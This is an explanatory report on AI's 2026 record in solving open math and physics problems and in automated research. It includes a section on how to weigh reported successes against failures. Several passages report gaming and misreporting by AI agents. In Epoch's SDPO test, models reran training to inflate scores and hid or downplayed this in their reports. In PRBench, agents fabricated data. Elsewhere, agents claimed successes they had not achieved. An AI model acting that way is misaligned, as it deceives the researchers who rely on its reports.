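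One map with a nonzero constant determinant that sends two different inputs to the same output would refute the Jacobian conjecture, because such a map has no inverse. By July, a search with Anthropic's model Fable had found a counterexample in three variables. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. A mathematician can check the original by multiplying out the determinant, confirming that everything except a constant cancels, and then putting in the two points. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

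A proof that something holds in every case takes more work to check, because one bad step can ruin it. Mathematicians can translate such a proof into Lean, a programming language in which a small, well-tested program checks each inference. They then only need to check that the opening statement in Lean matches the conjecture. This lets a model fail often without wasting anyone's time, because the computer rejects bad proofs.

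In djbinder's data, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-mentioned problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. So sceptics can't say that AI is good only at counterexamples, where a lucky find is enough.

### The nine-loop challenge

One of the best-documented AI results in physics began with a public challenge. Von Hippel used to work on scattering amplitudes, the formulas physicists use to predict what happens when particles collide. On 7 August 2026 he wrote on 4gravitons that he would really start to worry about AI when it did something meaningful in that field, and he gave some examples of problems that would qualify. One was to calculate the six-particle amplitude to nine loops in N=4 super-Yang–Mills theory, a simplified relative of the theories that describe real particles. Another was to determine whether a theory of gravity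 called N=8 supergravity gives infinite answers at seven loops. The AI could use only as much computing power as an academic can get.

Each loop is a further correction that brings a calculation closer to the exact answer. The work grows exponentially or faster with the number of loops, so most calculations stop at two or three. The physicist Anastasia Volovich first proposed the nine-loop test in June, at a conference in honour of Lance Dixon, whose group held the record of eight.

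In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026), von Hippel explains that he wanted a problem that was hard for computers because nobody can tell how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it, and computational difficulty felt more solid. Physicists knew in principle how to get to nine loops, but he expected the known method to need far too much computing power. An AI that did it on an academic budget would have had to find a way around that limit. That possibility worried him, because critics often dismiss frightening forecasts about AI by arguing that they would take more computers than anyone can build.

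At the end of August, two physicists at Anthropic told him that Claude had done it. Zhang Mengran (2026) gives the details in a report for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. The physicists used Fable 5.1, a publicly available model, in Claude Science, Anthropic's system for researchers. They described the problem in a one-sentence prompt and then only asked for a progress report every few hours. The run took several days.

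Claude used a method called the bootstrap, which Dixon and others had developed. A physicist who uses it doesn't add up all the ways in which the particles can interact. Instead, the physicist writes down the most general formula that the answer could have, with unknown coefficients, and then uses known physical requirements to eliminate candidates. Here is a toy version. Suppose the answer must have the form

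f(x) = a + bx + cx²

and that it has to be zero at x = 0, stay the same when x and 1 − x change places, and equal 1 at x = 1/2. The first requirement gives a = 0. The second gives c = −b, and the third then gives b = 4. So f(x) = 4x(1 − x), and nobody had to calculate f from first principles. The nine-loop answer has more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients, but the principle is the same.

Claude did the calculation by two independent routes, and all the coefficients agreed. Each route cost between $1,000 and $2,000. Claude could have misunderstood the problem in the same way both times, so Dixon's own verification afterwards matters more. The files are public, so anyone with the expertise can repeat his check.

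Dixon's group took twelve years to go from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023, and Claude added one more in a few days. That comparison exaggerates the speedup, because people were about to get there anyway. Another group got most of the nine-loop result at around the same time with much less help from AI. The computing barrier that von Hippel expected also didn't exist. According to 4gravitons, at least 90 percent of the computing went to running the language model, so the job would have needed about a tenth as much if a person had written the code. Claude met the challenge as von Hippel had worded it, but it did not get around a shortage of computing power, which is what he had designed the challenge to detect.

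He called the problem a lot easier than a Millennium problem, because it had "a clear recipe, honed and explained over multiple papers". The recipe is hard to follow, and he thinks many physicists will be surprised that an affordable system can follow it with little guidance, though he was not very surprised himself. He thinks the result shows what a theoretical physicist with a spare $1,000 can now do. His rule of thumb is that if you can't solve a problem, but think that someone from another field or a better programmer could, then AI can probably solve it.

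He drew no conclusion about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs. He sees quantum gravity, for example, as mainly a question of which uncomfortable consequences a physicist is willing to accept, and better technique does not settle that. But he doubts Anthropic could have done the nine-loop calculation six months earlier, and he thinks anyone who believes AI has a limit has to argue for it.

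His account should be read with care because Anthropic paid him for the guest post in which he first told the story, and he has not seen the logs of the run. He says that he signed nothing and that the company did not try to change his message. Anthropic's use of a public model is more reassuring, because other physicists who try similar problems will soon notice if the company understated how much help Claude had.

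### Open problems in physics

Ansari and colleagues, the Yale team that audited the physics benchmarks, also tested AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics. Agents of this kind had succeeded on open conjectures in mathematics, but in physics they made considerably less progress and did not fully solve any of the problems.

This is weak evidence on its own. Ansari and colleagues mention the trial in their conclusion but don't say which problems were tried or how many. If an agent has a 9 percent chance of solving each problem, as in OpenAI's October batch, it will solve none of five problems about 60 percent of the time. The budgets may also have been very different. OpenAI spent millions on Navier–Stokes alone, and several of the year's mathematical results came from models that outsiders could not use.

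Other physicists have noticed the same gap, though. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems and found that the best could do the calculations accurately without hints. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day. Accuracy changed little when the agents had no access to the web or to background papers, so they had apparently memorised much of the literature. The physicists who ran the test still felt they had to discuss why agents so good at solving problems had not yet led a breakthrough in theoretical physics.

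AI has contributed to new results in physics, usually with people in a larger role. The clearest case is *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), by Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The human physicists had found a loophole that made a certain amplitude nonzero, though many in the field would have expected it to be zero. They calculated it for several small numbers of particles and got messy formulas. They suspected that there was a simple formula for any number of particles but could not find it.

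Two OpenAI models then continued the work, according to von Hippel's reconstruction on his blog, 4gravitons. GPT-5.2 Pro found that the formulas became much simpler in one special region and guessed the general rule from the simplified versions. An internal model, given a more specific prompt, ran for twelve hours, arrived at the same rule and proved it. Von Hippel thinks the guess was easy once the formulas were simple. He found the proof more interesting because it begins with an old-fashioned technique that none of the human authors regularly used. He compares the whole contribution to several months of work by an unusually bright student. But he could not tell how much the people had put into the prompts, because the published accounts included neither the prompts nor the output. He thought this omission was inappropriate for a paper meant to show off a new technology.

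Anthropic (2026), in a February roundup of AI in science, makes a similar point about its competitor's result. It says the problem suited a language model because solving it mainly required spotting structure in complicated formulas. People made the main discovery, that the amplitude isn't zero. The simple formula is still useful, and the team reported that it had already applied the same approach to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

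Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026) report another success in *Solving an open problem in theoretical physics using AI-assisted discovery*. Ansari and colleagues cite it among results that depended on expert guidance or outside verification. Matthew Schwartz, the Harvard physicist who supervised Claude through a paper, has since looked for problems that suit the model. According to the summary of his *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the connections Claude found to other sciences were often correct but unremarkable until experts in those fields helped choose the questions.

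### What the solved problems have in common

Almost every success in this section started from a precisely stated problem. Mathematicians had settled the exact wording of the famous conjectures long before any AI was given them, and the nine-loop amplitude is just as definite. In the gluon case, people turned a vague suspicion into a set of formulas and a clear question about them.

The successes also took much less work to check than to discover. Checking the Jacobian counterexample takes a little algebra. For the nine-loop result, there was a second way to reach the answer and an expert who knew exactly what to test.

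AI can evidently solve open problems without a known recipe, since nobody had one for Navier–Stokes or the Jacobian conjecture, but having one seems to reduce the cost. The nine-loop calculation, which had a recipe, cost a few thousand dollars, while Navier–Stokes cost $15 million. This is weak evidence, because it compares only two problems and they differ greatly in difficulty. But it fits von Hippel's impression that the best systems can now follow complicated recipes reliably.

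Much of physics lacks the first two advantages. A physicist may have to decide which effects to ignore, or whether an approximation still holds in a new setting, and Lean cannot check that decision unless someone first turns it into a mathematical statement. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. It tested 26 set-ups on tasks that 42 physicists built from their own research, and the most successful set-up passed 46 of 168 attempts. Reviewers who read the agents' work attributed the leading systems' failures mainly to loose reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, and less to gaps in knowledge. A proof checker catches loose reasoning in mathematics with almost no effort, and the model can try again, but in physics the same mistake may reach the final paper.

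If this is right, AI should advance fastest in the parts of physics that most resemble mathematics, such as amplitudes. The gap between these and other parts of physics would narrow as physicists learn to state their problems more exactly or find easier ways to test an answer. It would also narrow if the models became more careful.

### Is solving the problem the point?

Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. They think this harms mathematics because mathematicians want understanding, and a solution is only a proxy for it.

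For most of history, solving hard problems was a good proxy for progress, because people could rarely solve one without inventing ideas that others could reuse. Fermat's Last Theorem has few direct applications, but number theorists constantly use the methods that Andrew Wiles and others developed to prove it. An AI's solution might contain no reusable idea, or it might contain a good one that is explained so badly that nobody uses it.

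Something like the latter happened on 23 August. The surface of an ordinary ball can carry a consistent system of complex-number coordinates, and geometers had long wondered whether its six-dimensional counterpart, the six-sphere, can too. Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that it can, in a paper of nearly 100 pages that he had written using Claude. Mohammed Abouzaid, a geometer at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that the six-sphere was in some sense the simplest such space for which the answer had been unknown. He also complained that the paper was very poorly written.

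The natural reply to the medallists is that a theorem is useful even to someone who has never understood its proof. The Riemann hypothesis is the best example, since mathematicians had spent decades proving results that began by assuming it. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upwards

|π(x) − li(x)| < √x × ln(x) / 8π

Here π(x) is the number of primes up to x, li(x) is a standard formula that estimates it, and the π on the right is the usual 3.14. For x = 10²⁰, the estimate is off by at most about 18 billion. There are more than two billion billion primes in that range, so the error is less than one part in a hundred million. Before November this bound depended on a guess, but it is now a theorem that people can use without reading the new proof.

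The strength of this reply depends on the problem. It is strong when other work depends on the answer, as with the Riemann hypothesis, and djbinder's ranking by mentions probably favours problems of that kind. It is much weaker when a problem was valuable mainly because attempts to solve it led to new theory. In that case, we gain the useful knowledge only when someone works out why the answer is true, and so far that has taken an expert's time. For example, Tao wrote his "digestion" of the Jacobian counterexample even though anyone could already confirm that it was correct.

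## Can AI carry a research project from question to finding?

Nearly all the open problems that AI solved in 2026 were exact statements that mathematicians had already judged worth proving. A research project usually starts without such a statement, so the researcher has to choose the question, and a bad choice can waste a year even if every later step is sound. If the method fails, the researcher has to decide whether to repair it, replace it or give up. Nobody else has the answer, so the researcher also has to judge when the evidence is strong enough to publish.

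Suppose a hospital wants a warning when its patients no longer resemble the people in its prediction model's training data. A researcher could try dozens of warning signals. If the first six fail, it may be that no signal works, that the tests were too small, or that the seventh would have worked. An AI that excels at closed-ended problems can still draw the wrong conclusion from those failures.

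In end-to-end research, AI takes a project from the question to a written finding without human help. Most attempts have been in machine learning, where experiments run on a computer and need no laboratory.

### Inside an automated research system

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built the best-known system of this kind, the AI Scientist. The second version, which Yamada and colleagues described in 2025, works in stages much like those of a human project:

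1. A language model proposes ideas and searches the literature for earlier work on each.
2. An agent writes code for a first experiment and runs it. If the code crashes, the agent tries to fix it. If it works, the agent makes several variants, and a model picks the most promising one to develop further, so the experiments branch like a tree.
3. The agent tunes the settings, runs the main experiments and removes parts of the method one at a time to see which of them matter.
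4. A model writes the paper and then reviews the draft as a referee would.

Sakana submitted three of the system's papers for blind review at a workshop of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as it had agreed with the organisers beforehand. The paper reported that a technique meant to help neural networks handle new combinations of familiar elements had not helped.

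This showed that AI could write the code, run the experiments and produce a paper that reviewers found sound enough for a workshop. People had picked three of 40 AI-generated ideas, so it was not quite end-to-end research, as Trehan and Chopra (2026) note in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. The bar was also fairly low, since Sakana put the usual acceptance rate at such workshops at 60 to 70 percent. At 60 percent, three ordinary submissions would have a 94 percent chance of at least one acceptance. Sakana judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

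Even acceptance at a main conference would be weak evidence, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* When NeurIPS, another leading conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A company can also announce only its successes, as it can with open problems.

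### Four attempts and one paper

Trehan and Chopra tested how far language models could get with little specialised software around them. Their agents combined pairs of published papers into new ideas, up to 15 in each of three areas of machine learning. People chose the final four after asking the researchers who wrote the source papers whether the ideas were good and feasible. Gemini 2.5 Pro then did the planning and evaluation, and two Claude models from 2025 wrote and ran the code.

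Three of the four projects failed while the agents were building the method or evaluating the results. The fourth tested whether measuring how much a model's answers vary in meaning can detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the model's safety training. It found that this often fails, and explained why. The paper was one of 48 accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science, an experimental conference that required an AI as first author. Most of its four reviewers, three AIs and one person, considered it borderline.

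Trehan and Chopra describe six kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Falling back on defaults from training data | The agent installed an old version of a software library after its instructions had told it to search for the newest |
| Drifting from the plan | When a training run took too long, the agent replaced the method under study with a simpler, more familiar one |
| Losing track of earlier work | The agent made up new settings when it should have used those in the plan, and later misused functions it had written itself |
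| Declaring success too early | The agent reported that it had confirmed a hypothesis when the experiment had produced only a dummy signal |
| Knowing too little about the field | The agent carried on with a comparison although the standard method, as it had built it, scored 95 percent below its published level |
| Weak scientific taste | The agent ran an experiment with only one random starting point, so nobody could tell an effect from chance |

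They based these categories on reading the agents' work and did not count how often each failure occurred. On the conference's form, they rated the successful project as at least 95 percent AI for experimental design, execution and writing. That rating overstates how independent the system was. At one point the successful project produced meaningless output, and the agents did not flag it until a person stepped in. People also ended most of the failed experiments and edited the paper to tone down its claims. Without this help, the success rate might well have been zero.

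### Unpublished questions, graded by their authors

Kirgis and colleagues used a method they call shadow evaluation to avoid the weaknesses of peer review. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

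They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about how a language model's personality traits are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data, a problem much like the hospital's. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credit, web access, and five days, which the team later extended to six.

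The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. The graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But they clearly rejected both papers, giving the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6.

The agents went wrong mostly in the decisions they made between experiments. The agent working on personality had planned to spend around two days exploring three methods, but settled on the first after five hours because it gave some basic positive results. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap" and a "proof by example"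 fallacy. Most of the data came from artificial changes the agent had made to ordinary datasets, so the tests would have been weak evidence even for a narrower claim.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised much the same objections. One of them pointed out that six failed statistics do not establish that nothing works. In some fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not start again with a better experiment. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. (The reviewer's verdicts were correct, but since both papers were bad, nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good one.)

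The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and that they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team in future. These limitations are good reasons to repeat the test with other teams, but they matter less because the verdicts weren't close.

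The study also leaves out the first step of a project, choosing a question, because experts did that for the agents. Trehan and Chopra's agents did propose their own questions, but people filtered the proposals.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI, the research group that corrected FrontierMath, tested whether an AI could independently invent SDPO, a recent training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Owen and Bye (2026) summarise the results in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each received 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and had to find a training method that beat a strong existing one.

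On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. But the method slowed training, and part of the gain came from reruns unrelated to the method. Epoch corrected for both and put the figure at 15 percent, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, contrary to the model's claim.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten runs will typically beat the average by about 1.5 points even when the method has no effect. Both models recognised in their reasoning that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained). Its final report mentioned the reruns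 only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. A reader would have had to check the underlying runs to find out that the scores were inflated.

The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not mention this in its report. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO, but stopped after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, so the models had trouble making the idea work even when they started with it.

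Epoch chose SDPO because it had worked, so the comparison holds the AI to a high standard. Many human researchers with the same computing budget would also have failed to invent anything as good. The test shows that the models fell short of a successful human project, but it gives little evidence of how they compare with an average one. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic also deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, which may have held it back here.

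### Reproducing physics papers

Repeating a finished project should be easier than carrying out a new one, because the question, method and answer already exist. Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this with *PRBench*, a set of 30 published physics papers from 11 subfields. Research groups at Peking University chose the papers and first reproduced the results themselves. An agent then had to read each paper, write the simulation from scratch and generate the numbers behind the paper's figures.

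The best agent, which used GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34 percent. The overall score combines four marks:

0.05 × method + 0.30 × code + 0.60 × data + 0.05 × completeness

The agent scored 78 percent for understanding the method and 92 percent for completeness, but only 43 percent for correct code and 21 percent for accurate data. Its overall score was 34 percent, because accurate data counted for 60 percent of the total, correct code for 30 percent, and the other two marks for 5 percent each. Qiu and colleagues counted a reproduction as successful only if all four marks were above 90 percent. None of the six agents they tested achieved that on any paper.

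Many of the failures came from small slips in code that otherwise looked right. In one task, the agent left out a factor of *i*, the square root of −1, and a whole table of results came out as "not a number". In another, the paper used *k* for the tension of the "string" that binds quarks together, but the agent took it for κ, a setting in modern simulation software. Such code often runs without an error message, and the agents hardly ever traced a strange result to its cause.

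Some agents also made up data. In a simulation of interacting quantum particles, an agent's program skipped a crucial stage of the calculation. The agent then drew the figures from simple decay formulas with constants it had typed in. Some of the values were wrong by orders of magnitude. The files had the right format, so a reader who looked only at the output could easily have missed the fabrication. The agents had been explicitly told not to do this, but they seem to have forgotten the instructions over a long run.

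The Yale audit gives some reason to be suspicious of a score this low. Another AI agent did the marking, and papers often leave out details that affect the result. But physicists had already reproduced every result, and a second expert had checked each task, which removes many of the faults that spoiled the other benchmarks. The limits on time and memory may have lowered the agents' scores somewhat, but they don't explain the invented data.

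### Hypotheses that reached the laboratory

Two biomedical systems, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, have had more success, in projects where people and AI divided the work. *Nature* published papers on both in 2026. FutureHouse is the laboratory that had examined the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

A researcher gives Co-Scientist a goal. Some of its agents propose hypotheses, and others criticise them. The system then compares the hypotheses in pairs and rates them the way chess players are rated. A hypothesis rated 200 points above another should win about three in four comparisons between them. The system revises the leading hypotheses and compares them again. The ratings show only which hypotheses a language model prefers, so they can't replace an experiment.

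Google reported three biomedical tests of Co-Scientist. The system suggested existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Specialists chose which ones to try, and some of the drugs slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory at doses patients could take. Co-Scientist also proposed new drug targets for liver fibrosis, the scarring of the liver. Researchers tested drugs that act on these targets in small lumps of lab-grown human liver tissue and saw less scarring.

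The third test was close to a shadow evaluation. A team at Imperial College London had discovered that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by picking up tails from different viruses, which let them enter different hosts. The team had not yet published this when it gave Co-Scientist the question, and the system's leading hypothesis matched the discovery. José Penadés, one of the team's leaders, told *New Scientist* that the pieces of the answer had already appeared in separate publications. The AI had put them together, which is useful but a smaller achievement than starting from nothing. The team's own experiments, from years of earlier work, confirmed the hypothesis.

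Robin took part in more stages of a project. People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. Robin searched the literature, suggested helping the cells at the back of the eye to clear waste, and proposed drugs and an experiment to test them. People did the laboratory work, and Robin analysed the data. One drug helped the cells clear more waste, so Robin proposed measuring which genes it affected. Those measurements pointed to a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells. In a further round, Robin suggested ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, and it worked better than the first drug.

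The laboratory confirmed that ripasudil has this effect in cultured cells. Nobody has yet shown that it slows the disease in animals or patients, and many drugs that work in a dish fail when tested in them. The leukaemia and liver results have the same limit. Both systems' developers also chose which projects to publish, so a success rate can't be estimated from these cases.

The biomedical projects are consistent with the shadow evaluations on one point, that AI can propose sensible hypotheses. In the biomedical projects, specialists chose the disease, and hypotheses were kept or rejected based on an experiment outside the AI's control. The machine-learning agents had to make more of these decisions themselves, and this was what they did worst. Schwartz's physics paper with Claude also had an expert in charge throughout.

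### Stopping too soon

Trehan and Chopra's agents reported successes they had not achieved, while the agent working on tables reported that something was impossible. In both cases, the agent drew a firm conclusion from weak evidence and built the rest of the project on it. A good researcher would ask what else could explain the result and run the experiment most likely to prove it wrong. The agents in PRBench made a similar mistake when they accepted a program's output because the program had finished running.

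*ResearchGym* (2026), another test of agents on machine-learning research, also found that agents were overconfident in weak hypotheses, and that they used time and resources poorly. They did not succeed reliably, but in one run an agent beat the method of a paper that ICML, another major conference, had picked as one of its best.

Researchers don't agree on the cause. Some of Kirgis's co-authors blame a lack of creativity, while others think the agents stuck to an early belief. Trehan and Chopra suspect that developers train models to please people, which rewards optimistic reports. They also point out that scientists rarely publish their failed attempts, so models have few examples of someone abandoning an idea for good reasons.

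Newer models are clearly better at the engineering. Trehan and Chopra's agents struggled with software libraries in 2025. The agents in the shadow evaluations overcame every technical obstacle except a bug in OpenClaw itself. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered the question beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they could not fix.

Judgment shows less sign of progress. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables, this time with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. The model found a dataset with real changes in it, which the first agent had hardly used, but it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and still ran experiments that were too small. In the more recent *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even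 the two in the title, which were the strongest available. These tasks were not complete research projects, so the results are only indirect evidence.

Newer models seem to overstate their results less than older ones on some tasks but not on others. GPT-5.6 Sol inflated its score in Epoch's test, but in the shadow evaluation it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. Epoch had asked it to beat an existing method's score, a goal that lucky runs could help it meet. For the shadow evaluation, Kirgis and colleagues had asked for a paper that would satisfy a critical reviewer. If the different instructions explain the different behavior, people who use agents could reduce overstatement by changing what they ask for, without waiting for a better model.

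These samples are small. Trehan and Chopra made four attempts, Epoch used one human invention, and the shadow evaluations covered two questions. Before those evaluations, the colleagues gave an agent a median 30 percent chance of writing a paper worth at least a weak acceptance. If that estimate was right, both papers would still have failed about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The results rule out an agent that nearly always succeeds, but not one that succeeds in a third of its projects.

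The models tested were also less capable than the best available in December 2026. Trehan and Chopra used models from 2025, the PRBench agents were from the start of 2026, and the main shadow evaluations used Opus 4.8. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

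## How should failures and successes be weighed against each other?

By the end of 2026, an optimist could point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, and a pessimist to AI-written research papers that expert graders had firmly rejected. Both results are real, so more examples of either kind won't settle the argument. It helps more to ask how surprising each result would be if the other side were right. Statisticians measure this with the likelihood ratio, the probability of an observation under one view divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 means the observation favours neither view.

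### What a single answer is worth

Suppose an optimist thinks a model can solve the kind of problem in a physics test, and a pessimist thinks it can't. Suppose also that a capable model would fail 60 percent of the questions, because of errors in the questions and the answer key, while an incapable model would fail 95 percent. These percentages are invented for illustration. A failure is then 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, times as likely if the pessimist is right. A success is 0.40/0.05, or 8, times as likely if the optimist is right.

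If experts repair the test so that a capable model fails only 10 percent of the questions, a failure favours the pessimist by 9.5 to 1 and a success favours the optimist by 18 to 1. The errors in the original test had cut the weight of a failure to about a sixth of its repaired value, and the weight of a success to a little under half. The errors weaken successes less because an incapable model rarely gives the answer in the key, whatever is wrong with the other questions.

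Leaked answers have the opposite effect. If an incapable model gets 60 percent of the questions right because it saw their answers in training, a success is only weak evidence that a model is capable.

| Test (invented numbers) | Capable model fails | Incapable model fails | A failure favours the pessimist by | A success favours the optimist by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many errors | 60% | 95% | 1.6 to 1 | 8 to 1 |
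| Repaired | 10% | 95% | 9.5 to 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Leaked answers | 10% | 40% | 4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

We can update a belief by multiplying its odds by the likelihood ratio. An optimist who starts at 4 to 1 in the model's favour should fall only to about 2.5 to 1 after one failure on the faulty test. If the failure were on the repaired test instead, the optimist should fall from 4 to 1 in favour to about 2.4 to 1 against. The audit by Ansari and colleagues showed that the physics benchmarks of 2025 were closer to the faulty test.

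Repeated failures on a benchmark strengthen the pessimist's case only up to a limit, because one bad marking program can reject every answer in a batch. If there is a 10 percent chance of that, a capable model has at least a 10 percent chance of failing everything, so no number of failures can favour the pessimist by more than 10 to 1. If the errors were independent, ten failures in a row on the faulty test would favour the pessimist by 1.58¹⁰, or about 100 to 1. After a long run of failures, having an expert read ten of the rejected answers is more useful than running another thousand questions.

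### Successes without a count of attempts

Selective reporting makes successes look better than they are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company tries 1,000 problems, solves each with a probability of only 0.5 percent, and reports only what it solves. The chance that it will have at least one success to announce is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

If the success rate were 10 percent, an announcement would be practically certain. The likelihood ratio between the two rates is therefore almost exactly 1, so we can't tell from the announcement whether a model solves one problem in ten or one in 200. The number of solved problems would distinguish the two, because the better model would solve about 100 and the worse one about five.

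Much of the evidence from mathematics has come without that number. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quoted Terence Tao on "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, adds that companies often don't disclose how much computing they used, how much people helped, or how close the solution was to published work. OpenAI's October release was better, because we know its 372 problems came from about 4,000. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI described 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, or roughly 6 percent of everything the model tried. An earlier OpenAI announcement had put the success rate at 45 percent, but the company may have chosen those problems differently or spent more on each. It published the prompts for only ten of the October proofs,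 so outsiders can't judge how much people helped with the others.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", so they designed a benchmark that also counts failed attempts. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult among the 652 still open. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, on its own, with one attempt, $300 and 72 hours. Of the five models tested, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent, and the other four solved none.

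Epoch AI also ran GPT-6 Astra on the same problems less systematically, with more money and repeated attempts, and reported all of it in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The model solved three more. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, so a company that published only those could have said that AI solves important open problems for less than $1,400 each. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. That total includes 172 failed attempts on other problems.

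The 3 percent probably understates what GPT-6 Astra can do in mathematics, because a model might find a proof and then run out of money while translating it into Lean. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the disproof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet translated into Lean. A failure on this benchmark is therefore weaker evidence of poor mathematical ability than a failure on a test that accepts ordinary proofs.

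A company that publishes every attempt can still exaggerate its model's reliability if it uses the same results to choose which tasks to advertise and to measure success on them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets every kind of task right 80 percent of the time. A tester tries each kind ten times and calls a kind "reliable" if at least nine attempts succeed. By luck, about 38 percent of the kinds pass, and the model's average success rate in the attempts that qualified them is 93 percent. To avoid this error, the tester can use half of the attempts to choose the reliable tasks and the other half to measure reliability.

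Pessimists can make the same mistake of judging from selected examples. Someone who asks a good model 1,000 questions will almost certainly get a few absurd answers. Like a list of triumphs, a collection of these is little evidence of how often the model is right or wrong.

Some claims can be judged without knowing how many times AI failed. If a pessimist says that a language model can never prove a new theorem, one such proof refutes that, even after a million failures. But estimating how much AI raises research productivity requires knowing the number of failures, because failed attempts also take time and money.

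### When an unreliable assistant saves time

A success rate still doesn't tell a scientist whether to use a model. For one piece of work, let

- H be the hours the expert would need alone;
- a be the hours spent prompting the assistant, and v the hours spent checking its answer;
- p be the probability that the answer is right;
- e be the share of wrong answers that slip through the check;
- L be the hours that each of those eventually costs.

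The expert always spends a + v hours. A right answer needs nothing more. If the answer is wrong and the expert notices, she does the work herself, which takes H hours. A wrong answer that she misses costs L hours. On average, the work therefore takes

a + v + (1 − p)[(1 − e)H + eL]

The assistant saves time if this is less than H, which rearranges to

a + v + (1 − p)e(L − H) < pH

The left-hand side is the time spent prompting and checking, plus the extra work caused by missed mistakes, and the right-hand side is the work that correct answers save.

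Suppose a calculation would take an expert 100 hours. She spends 2 hours on the prompt and 10 on checking, the assistant is right 30 percent of the time, and a missed mistake wastes 400 hours. (These numbers are also invented.) Correct answers save 30 hours on average. If she misses 10 percent of the wrong answers, the left-hand side is 2 + 10 + 0.7 × 0.1 × (400 − 100) = 33 hours, so using the assistant loses 3 hours on average. If she misses only 2 percent, the left-hand side falls to 16.2 hours, and using the assistant saves about 14.

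If checking caught every error, the assistant would save time overall if it was right more than 12 percent of the time. This is the strongest argument against dismissing AI for its failure rate. But if checking took 50 hours, the assistant would have to be right more than 52 percent of the time, and if checking took as long as doing the work, the assistant could never save time.

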